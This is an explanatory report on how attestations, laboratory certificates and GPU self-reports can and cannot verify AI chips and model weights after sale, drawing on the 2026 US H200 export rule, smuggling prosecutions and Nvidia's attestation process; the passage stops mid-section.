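# Verifying AI Chips and Models After Sale: Can Attestations Bind Later Modification?

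## What does an attestation assert, and for how long?

An attestation is a statement by an identified party or device that something was in a given state at a given time. AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, often come with attestations. So do model weights, the learned numbers that a model's developer stores as a file. Laboratories certify chips, chips sign reports on their own firmware (the low-level software that runs them), and developers sign the files they release. An attestation made only once, typically at export, sale or release, is a point-in-time certificate. The chip or file then stays in use for years, during which people can alter, move or repurpose it.

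Suppose that on 1 March a manufacturer ships 1,000 AI chips to a data-centre company abroad, and a developer signs and publishes the weights of a language model as a single file. A laboratory has certified that the chips match their specification, and each chip signs a report of its firmware when the buyer first switches it on. Twelve months later, a hospital wants to rent some of the chips and run the model on patient records, and the export authority in the manufacturer's country wants to know whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Both have only the paperwork of 1 March. That paperwork would still be accurate even if the buyer had since changed the firmware, sold forty of the chips, or trained the model further on its own data, because it describes the chips and the model only as they were when it was issued.

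### A certificate, a device's report and a publisher's signature

The word "attestation" has two meanings, both listed in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In computer security, a device attests by signing measurements that its hardware holds in protected storage, so that whoever asked for them can validate them. In testing and inspection, a person or body attests by issuing a statement that something meets specified requirements. NIST takes the second meaning from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

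The laboratory's certificate for the 1,000 chips is the same kind of attestation as the inspector's. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for a statement by an independent third party; if the manufacturer had tested its own chips, it would have issued a "declaration". Either statement has a scope, and ISO/IEC note that the assurance does not "of itself" give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. Validation, which can apply to a claim about an intended future use, confirms only that the claim is plausible. On 1 March, the laboratory can therefore verify the speed it measured in February, but nobody can verify that the buyer will go on serving only civilian customers.

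ISO/IEC define "surveillance" as systematically repeating an assessment so that the resulting statement stays valid. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement if the chips no longer meet the requirements, but someone has to re-examine the chips to find out. A laboratory that tested the chips in February and has no further access to them therefore has no grounds to withdraw its statement.

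A chip can produce a new signed report whenever someone asks, without a site visit, which is a great advantage over a paper attestation. But the report covers only what the chip was designed to measure, and it can be trusted only as far as the chip can resist tampering by its owner.

The developer's signature on the weight file differs again because it applies to a string of bits. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Neither assurance covers whether the model is accurate, safe or legal to export.

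### Hashes, signatures and chains of certificates

Signed reports and signed files use the same few tools. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies a family of functions that reduce a message of almost any length to a digest of between 160 and 512 bits. SHA-256, one of these functions, reduces a 140-gigabyte weight file, which holds about a trillion bits, to 256 bits, or 64 characters. A hash function is secure if nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a given hash or find two different files with the same hash. Changing a single bit of the weight file will almost certainly change its hash.

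A hash mismatch, though, doesn't show how much the model has changed or whether the change matters. Rounding off one weight causes a mismatch, and so does substituting a completely different model.

To make a digital signature, the signer's software hashes the file and combines the hash with a secret key to produce a short value. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that value against the file. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, and the signer cannot easily deny it.

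A public key is just a number, so the checker also needs to know whose it is. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the usual method on the internet. A certification authority signs a small data structure, also called a certificate, that ties the key to a named person or system. If the checker does not know the authority's own key, another authority can vouch for it with a further certificate, and so on until the chain reaches a key the checker already holds. For one of the 1,000 chips, the chain might run from the chip's key to the manufacturer's factory key and then to the manufacturer's master key, which the hospital's software has had since installation. This kind of certificate ties a key to a name but does not show that the chip works as advertised, which is for the laboratory to assess.

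Certificates for keys also handle time better than most paper documents do. Each has an expiry date in the signed text. If the key leaks before then, the authority adds the certificate's serial number to a revocation list, which it reissues every hour, day or week. Anyone who relies on the list may therefore learn of the leak up to a week late. Asking an online service shortens the delay, but, as Cooper points out, the checker then has to trust the service.

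When a chip starts up, a protected part of it hashes the firmware and settings to produce a measurement. The manufacturer publishes a reference value, the measurement that an unaltered chip should show. If the two match, the chip has loaded the firmware that the manufacturer released. The protected part, with its secret key, is the root of trust, which NIST's *roots of trust* entry defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The trust is implicit because no component beneath the root checks it. An attacker who extracts the secret key can sign any report, and every signature in the chain will still verify.

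### Who reports, who checks and who relies

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for signed device reports. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, although people often call it a standard. It separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and against endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. In the example, the chip is the attester, the hospital is the relying party, and the verifier might be a service that the manufacturer runs.

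One organisation can fill several roles. If the manufacturer endorses the keys, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, the hospital has to trust that one company at every step.

An attestation result can reach a relying party by two routes, which differ in how old the result may be when it is used. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and can show it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The laboratory's certificate of 1 March follows the passport model, so the data-centre company can show it to the hospital a year later without the laboratory knowing.

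Someone must also grant or withhold something based on the verdict. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind many hardware-security specifications, points out that security does not improve if the verifier merely files its results in a log that nobody reads. One of the uses that Birkholz and colleagues describe ties chips to weights in this way. A manufacturer gives a device an encrypted model and releases the key only after the device has passed attestation.

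### Identity, configuration, location and use

It helps to distinguish four properties, because a genuine chip can run the wrong firmware, or run the right firmware in the wrong country.

| Property | For the 1,000 chips | For the weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which chip this is, and who made it | Which release this is, and who published it |
| Configuration | Firmware version and security settings | The exact weights |
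| Location | The site or country where the chip stands | The machines that hold a copy |
| Use | The work the chip does, and for whom | The tasks the model performs, and for whom |

An attestation can identify a chip at two levels. A valid manufacturer's key shows that the chip is one of that maker's products, but not that it belongs to a specific set of 1,000 chips. Birkholz and colleagues give the parallel of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain brand.

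Signed measurements are strongest as evidence of configuration. A matching hash shows that the software is the expected software, but not that it is good. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it leads to something such as an audit.

Location and use are harder to attest. The Trusted Computing Group lists whether a device is in the expected data centre among the questions a verifier may ask, but it has in mind a cloud company that already knows the answer because it controls its own supply chain and buildings. An export authority does not already know where the chip is. A firmware hash also cannot distinguish a chip used to translate medical letters from one used to design missiles, because both can run identical firmware.

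### From 1 March to a year later

Software engineers have long had a name for relying on an old check. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in the non-profit's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks a resource and then uses it, although the resource can change in between in a way that invalidates the check. The gap that worries programmers is usually a fraction of a second, but in the example it is a year.

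The hospital can conclude that a claim true on 1 March is still true only if the object is the same, its state cannot change unnoticed, and the evidence is fresh.

An attestation can be correct about one object while a different object is in use. In one of MITRE's examples, a program checks whether a user may write to a file with a certain name, then opens the file with that name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. Similarly, a hash taken of a weight file on 1 March will always be correct for those bits, but the buyer can later load other weights under the same name. Chips can also be substituted if their reports do not carry a key unique to each chip, because an untouched chip can then produce reports on behalf of another that has been removed from the building.

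*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) shows why an attested state must not be able to change unnoticed. Its example is an electricity meter that reports on its own software once a day. An attacker installs altered software, falsifies the readings, and restores the original just before the next report, so every report is truthful even though the readings are false. Likewise, the hospital could not learn from two clean reports a year apart whether anything had changed between them. The paper's remedy is a small hardware component that records when anything last wrote to program memory and keeps that record where software cannot alter it. The signed report includes the record, so the verifier learns how long the memory has held its current contents. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built this for cheap microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes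 of memory. The reasoning also applies to AI chips, but whether the hardware could be built for them is a separate question.

Such a record helps only if someone requests a current one, because otherwise a device could send back an old, clean report. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), explains that the usual defence is for the verifier to send a random challenge that the device must work into its reply, which an old report could not contain. The device's state can still change immediately after it signs, so, according to Birkholz and colleagues, a protocol can only reduce the age of the evidence to something the relying party will accept. Similarly, MITRE says that shortening the gap between checking a resource and using it in software makes an attack harder but does not fix the fault. Locking the resource before checking it is better, where possible.

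All of this assumes that the root of trust is intact. Banks and colleagues note that remote attestation protocols generally ignore physical attacks, because defending against them is infeasible in most settings. Ignoring them is reasonable when the device is on the verifier's own premises, but the buyer of the 1,000 chips has them in its own building, with its own technicians, for as long as it likes.

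### Detection, prevention and liability

The hold that an attestation has on the future is its binding, and the word covers three different things.

Binding by detection means that a later change will show. Hashes, signatures and device reports all work this way. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon state explicitly that attestation does not stop anyone from modifying a device afterwards, but lets a verifier find out by checking.

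Binding by prevention means that nobody can make the change, or that the altered chip or model will not work. The simplest form is memory that cannot be rewritten. The same paper notes that the owner then cannot install legitimate updates either. Nobody can patch security holes in the firmware of such a chip. A milder form is to withhold a model's decryption key from any device that fails attestation, which works only until someone obtains the key.

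Binding by liability makes somebody answerable for a change without preventing it. For example, under *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, US export rules applied by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), all statements and certifications are "deemed to be continuing in effect". Anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing as soon as they receive information from which a reasonably prudent person would conclude that a material fact or intention has changed, or may change. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties and bar a company from exporting. The regulation gives these statements the legal force that, according to ISO/IEC, a certificate lacks by itself.

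The duty to notify applies only to the person who made the statement, and only to what that person learns. If the data-centre company told BIS that the chips would stay on its site and then sells forty of them, it must report the sale. If a customer secretly removes forty chips and the company has no sign of it, the company does not yet have to report anything. The rule therefore does little to deter a buyer who is prepared to lie unless someone can detect the violation. The developer's signature on the weight file gives even weaker assurance about later changes. Comparing hashes will reveal that the weights have changed, but the signature does not stop the buyer from training the model further, and the buyer need not tell anyone unless a licence or a law requires it.

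## What do certificates and inspections of AI chips establish?

US export law now contains something very like the laboratory certificate for the 1,000 chips. BIS used to presume that it would refuse applications to sell certain AI chips to China. Since 15 January 2026, it has decided them case by case, as long as an independent American laboratory tests the chips before they leave and the exporter certifies a list of facts about the chips, the buyer and the intended use (Federal Register, 2026). Nearly every safeguard in the rule is a statement that somebody makes before the chips ship.

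### The limits and the certifications

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall under the limits.

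The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports of these chips to China from a third country, and transfers between companies inside China, still face a presumption of denial. Formally, this stops an approved buyer from reselling its chips, but in practice it stops only buyers who ask BIS for permission first.

The exporter must supply nine certifications with its application, or commit to supplying them before export. The table groups them by the period they cover and by who could check them.

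| What the exporter certifies or supplies | Period it concerns | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's specifications, and how many units US customers have received | Up to the application | The laboratory, for the specifications; BIS, from sales records |
| China and Macau have received no more than half as much computing power, in chips of this model, as US customers | Up to the application | BIS, from sales and export records |
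| The exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers | While the exporter fills the orders | BIS, from order books |
| No military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and no remote access for barred parties | As long as the chips work | The buyer; BIS, if it can see the buyer's site and records |
| How the buyer screens its customers and guards its site | When the buyer describes it | An inspector on a visit |
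| Intended remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other listed places | After delivery | The buyer |
| If the buyer rents out computing power, no transfer of weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users | As long as the weights exist | The buyer and its customers |
| A qualified laboratory will test every shipment | Before export | BIS, from the laboratory's certificate |

BIS can check the statements about the past from documents in the United States. The statements about who will use the chips, and for what, concern the years after delivery, and the evidence for them is in a Chinese data centre. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any methods it deems appropriate. None of the nine requires the buyer to admit an inspector, but BIS can add conditions to an individual licence.

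The exporter itself makes the certification, and its continuing duty to notify BIS covers only what it learns. The rule lets it verify the buyer's conduct through the buyer itself. The buyer knows most about how the chips are later used, but it is also the company that US law can least easily punish.

The promise about model weights is the most ambitious of the nine because it covers the chips' output as well as the chips themselves. The exporter must verify that the buyer and its cloud customers "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to any user whom the licence does not list, or without BIS's authorisation. This applies only when the buyer or end user rents out computing power, so a company that trains a model on its own chips for its own purposes makes no such promise. A file of weights also carries no mark of the chips that produced it. BIS could at least recognise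 an exact copy if it held a hash of each trained model, but the rule does not require anyone to submit one. The buyer could send a copy of the file to a third party, and every statement about the chips would still be true.

Critics doubted that the rule could be enforced as soon as it came out. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, predicted that the customer-screening requirements would be hard to enforce on Chinese cloud companies, according to Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called it "structurally very difficult" to verify end use inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200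 chips*, added that BIS lacks the resources and legal jurisdiction to enforce the rule there.

The administration defends the sales mostly on other grounds. Officials argued that the H200 is well behind Nvidia's best hardware, and that American competition would discourage Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from catching up. If that is right, a few diverted chips do less harm than the critics fear, but that argument does not explain why the government would ask for promises about military use that it cannot check. Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia's China chip sales* reported that sceptics thought guarantees from companies with links to the Chinese military could prove "toothless".

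### What the laboratory can find

Under the rule, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a company from China or another listed country, and must have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. It must also test the chips in the United States, so Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, have to pass through the country on their way to the buyer. Mint explained that they would have to do so anyway, because the government collects its 25% share of the sales as a tariff when the chips enter the United States.

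The laboratory confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections to other chips are at or below the figures in the licence application. The rule lists only measures of performance, although BIS announced the test as a check of "performance and security". A chip with a flaw in its firmware protections would pass, and so would one that somebody had altered without making it faster.

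The laboratory doesn't have to test every chip, either. It can pick a representative sample from each batch. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 chips have an alteration that the test would reveal, and that the laboratory draws 60 at random. The chance that the first chip is sound is 990 in 1,000. If it is, the chance that the next one is also sound is 989 in 999, and so on for 60 draws:

(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (931/941) ≈ 0.54

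The laboratory therefore has about a 46% chance of finding at least one altered chip. To raise that to 95%, it would have to test 258 of the 1,000. If only one chip in the batch were altered, 60 tests would have a 6% chance of finding it. If 100 were altered, the same 60 tests would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

Testing a sample is thus a good way to catch a manufacturer whose whole batch is faster than declared, which is what the laboratory is meant to look for under the rule, but a poor way to catch somebody who has altered a handful of chips. Testing all 1,000 would remove the sampling error and show how many altered chips the batch contained that day, but it would not show whether any were altered after they left the laboratory.

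BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to the easier review until it finds another. This gives laboratories a reason to be careful, but the rule has no provision for recalling chips that a disqualified laboratory has already passed.

### The rule since January

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and issued its own import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Most of the chips that Washington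 had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had booked $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said it had stopped shipping them to China. The company has not explained why.

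These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters gave earlier, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 chips. Either Nvidia has not yet booked the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or one of the numbers is wrong. If the stockpile is close to the reported size, it also raises doubts about what the certifications cover. The laboratory has finished its work on those chips, and the exporter described the buyer's physical security to BIS, not necessarily that of a warehouse on the way.

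Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November show that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). More than 30% of the chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms with links to the Chinese military (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*). Tencent, which was approved for 150,000 chips, had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew them, and put them back in June, after BIS had approved their licences.

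None of this necessarily broke the January rule, which relies on the export regulations' definition of a military end user, not on the Pentagon's list. But the government's view of three large customers changed within months of the approvals, which shows that an assessment of a buyer can go out of date, just as a test of a chip can.

BIS cleared a company called New Matrix, with an address in an industrial park north-west of Beijing. Reporters from The New York Times found the building empty, and the park's managers had no record of the company, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for a private equity firm under US restrictions. The company may operate somewhere else, and the empty building doesn't show where any chips went. But the January rule requires a description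 of the buyer's physical security, and the reporters' visit raised doubts about the listed address that the review either missed or resolved with evidence that isn't public.

### What a buyer's statement is worth

The promises in the January rule are a newer form of the end-user statement, an old document in which a buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. An exporter can generally rely on the statement unless it has reason for suspicion. The weakness is that the buyer writes the statement, even if that buyer intends to divert the goods.

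Exporters check a buyer's name against the Entity List, the list of restricted organisations that BIS maintains. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. A clean search therefore shows only that the government has not yet listed the company, which is very little evidence about a newly registered one.

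A Texas case shows how false paperwork can work at scale. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and falsified shipping papers to misstate the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

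In a related complaint, prosecutors alleged that other smugglers had used straw buyers, who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". A false claim about the customer can keep BIS from reviewing the sale at all, because nobody applies for a licence.

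### Inspections after delivery

In a post-shipment verification, a US official visits the buyer to check whether the goods are there and the buyer is using them as declared. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required the Commerce Department to make these visits for every computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second that went to China, Russia and certain other countries. The government had to raise this threshold repeatedly as ordinary machines exceeded it.

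Visits were rare for other sensitive exports. In 2004, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*. It found that Commerce had completed checks on 428 (about 6%) of the 7,680 licences it approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002.

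GAO found that on the visits that did take place, officials frequently did not check the licence conditions and often lacked the technical training to do so. Some buyers did not know what the conditions were, and China limited access to the sites. An unfavourable result might bring closer scrutiny of a company's next application, but Commerce could still approve it.

That evidence is more than twenty years old, and the officials have had time to improve their training. The number of chips is now the larger difficulty. H200s are usually installed eight to a server, so the 879,000 approved chips would fill about 110,000 servers. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. Nvidia has since tried to narrow that gap with tracking software.

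An accurate inspection can also fail to prevent smuggling. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see. The chips then went to China. The inspectors would have seen genuine chips in the right building, and their report would have been correct on the day they wrote it, but it could not cover the check-to-use gap that began when they left.

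### The Supermicro servers

In the Supermicro case, by contrast, the inspectors allegedly saw the wrong objects. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The three were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice president and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant.

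The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, from where they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China without a licence. Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

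According to prosecutors, the paperwork first had to satisfy Supermicro's own compliance staff. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records that named Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly helped to control access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

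Prosecutors allege that when Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replica servers for the auditors to count where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. They allege that the real servers had already left for China.

Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies in a rented warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and then packed the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this, and the Justice Department has published stills. The indictment also alleges that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

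Only Sun has admitted guilt. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The plea establishes that Sun took part in those conspiracies, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or anything against the other two defendants.

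Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the trial was due to start on 2 November and that the servers had gone through a Thai company to Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving them. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro says the scheme deceived the company too, and that its current senior leaders did not know about it.

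If the allegations about the dummies are true, the August audit and the December inspection established only that boxes with the right labels were in a warehouse on those two days. Both relied on serial numbers to match the objects in the room to the invoice, but serial-number stickers can be moved with a hair dryer. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws a lesson about companies policing themselves. But the same dummies were allegedly also there for the government's visit, so government inspections would have the same weakness.

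The threat of prison may deter other fixers, but Sun's prosecution has been slow. The largest shipments that prosecutors describe left in the spring of 2025, the charges came almost a year later, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. If the servers went where prosecutors say, their users will have had them for more than two years by then.

An inspector with better technical tools could have exposed the dummies in minutes. A non-working replica has no chip to hold a secret key, so it cannot sign a reply to a random challenge. The inspector would still have had to make sure that any reply came from a chip in the room rather than over a network from one in China.

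## How does a chip attest to its own state, and when does the report go stale?

Unlike the replica servers, a working GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia and AMD sell for AI, can sign a reply to a question its owner could not have predicted. Nvidia developed its attestation procedure largely for customers who rent GPUs and want to check their condition without relying on the owner's word. It has published only outlines of what happens inside the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest for the H100, a close relative of the H200, by intercepting messages between the chip and Nvidia's software.

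### From the factory key to the verdict

Suppose the hospital wants to check one of the 1,000 chips before sending it any patient records. The check relies on a secret number, the device identity key, that Nvidia burned into the chip's fuses at the factory. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can rewrite it. Nvidia also signed a certificate for the matching public key.

When the GPU starts, code fixed in the silicon loads the next piece of firmware and checks Nvidia's signature on it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs its reports. A chip that started with different firmware would therefore have a different attestation key.

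The hospital's verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. The device identity key certifies the attestation key, and three further certificates lead from the device to Nvidia's master key. Two of the five come from the GPU, and the others come from the driver, the software a computer uses to control its GPU. A tampered driver could supply a false master certificate with a false chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the master certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also uses Nvidia's online service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

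The verifier then challenges the GPU by sending it a random number, called a nonce. As *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key. The report that Gu and colleagues extracted from the H100 has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.

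The verifier uses those version numbers to look up reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files. It checks the files' signatures and compares each record in the report with the allowed values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails. A full match shows that the firmware is an unaltered Nvidia release, but not necessarily the newest, because the verifier looks up the values for whatever version the chip reported. A hospital that wants to keep out old releases with known security holes has to set its own minimum version.

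The verdict is a list of statements with an overall "true" or "false" at the top. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the list includes whether the nonce matched, whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked, whether the measurements matched, whether the chip started securely, and whether its debugging functions are on. The revocation service's answers include their own nonce, so an attacker cannot replay an old "good" response for a certificate that Nvidia has since revoked.

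A GPU in confidential mode, which hides a customer's data from the machine's owner, does not start accepting work just because it passes verification. The user or the data centre's control software must first mark it as ready, according to the documentation for Nvidia's attestation software. The hospital can run the verifier on its own machine, but it still relies on Nvidia for the keys, certificates and reference values, and on nobody having stolen the chip's attestation key.

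### What the report covers

Nvidia's GPU attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly", according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The driver itself runs on the CPU, so the CPU has to attest to it. One user in the thread had assumed that the "driver" measurements were hashes of the driver, but after loading a modified driver for another purpose, the user found that attestation still passed.

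In confidential mode, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the owner of the computer cannot read it. The CPU signs its own report on what the virtual machine contained when it started. Intel describes an arrangement in which its verifier checks the CPU's report and Nvidia's checks the GPU's. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing on the generation after the H100, where the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the chain of attestations passes verification.

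| Question about the chip | In the GPU's report? | Where else the evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Yes | |
| Which VBIOS and GPU firmware is it running? | Yes | |
| Are secure start-up and debugging set as expected? | Yes | |
| Has anyone altered the driver? | No | The CPU's report, in confidential mode |
| Which program and model is it running? | No | The CPU's report, for software present at launch |
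| Are the network cards and switches sound? | No, though it can list the switches the GPU connects to | Their own reports |
| What are the other servers in the cluster doing? | No | A separate report from each |
| Where is it? | No | |
| What is the work for? | No | |

Outside confidential mode, Nvidia's software can still attest the GPU, but the report contains nothing about the customer's program.

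According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, several models of network card and the latest switch chips have their own attestation. Nvidia's public service lists their reference values separately from those for GPUs, as an IETF wiki page shows. Even a thousand good GPU reports therefore don't cover a whole cluster. They don't establish how the machines are connected or whether they are all working on one large training run.

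Confidential mode helps the hospital by keeping its workload secret from the data-centre company, but it may hinder the export authority because it also hides the workload from any inspector the customer has not let in. Showing an outsider which model a chip is running requires an additional mechanism called attested inference.

### How old is the evidence?

The nonce shows that the GPU signed the report after the verifier sent its request. It does not show where the GPU was at the time or guarantee that the report's contents are recent. IETF's *RFC 9334*, the architecture document that defines the attester and the verifier, warns that a device may have generated the values long before it signed them. For example, the device may have measured its software at start-up and stored the result until a verifier requested it.

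In RFC 9334's formula, the verifier adds the time since it sent the nonce to the time the device reports between measuring and signing, and accepts the report only if the total is below a limit. Suppose the hospital sends its nonce at 09:00:00 and finishes checking the reply at 09:00:02, but the device took its measurements when it started 30 days ago. From the nonce alone, the hospital would conclude that the measurements are at most two seconds old. The formula gives 30 days and two seconds, but only if the device reports the 30 days truthfully. Nvidia's list of claims has no entry for when the GPU took its measurements, so the hospital cannot do this calculation for an Nvidia GPU.

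A challenge also needs a live connection and a verifier that records which nonce it sent to which chip. Signed timestamps avoid both requirements, because the device includes the time in its signed report and anyone can work out the report's age later. But the device then needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back, and according to the IETF document, many trusted execution environments have access only to a clock outside their protected area.

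Epochs are a compromise in which a separate service regularly sends the same marker to every device and verifier. A report that contains the current marker must have come after the service sent that marker. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, calls this service the "Epoch Bell". A verifier for the 1,000 chips would need to remember only the last few markers instead of 1,000 separate nonces. The draft includes a version of the marker that is at most 64 bytes long, because many existing attestation interfaces don't accept a longer challenge.

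Markers take time to travel, so the verifier has to accept slightly old ones, and the longer the delay it allows, the older the evidence it may accept. An attacker on the network can also hold markers back so that the verifier treats evidence from a past epoch as current, even though someone has since compromised the device. The IETF document warns that software for detecting missing or reordered markers does not stop this attack.

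How old is too old depends on the decision. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The roadside computer attests at regular intervals, so when the vehicle's request arrives, its last report has already aged. They define a freshness margin:

freshness margin = maximum acceptable age − (time of decision − time of evidence)

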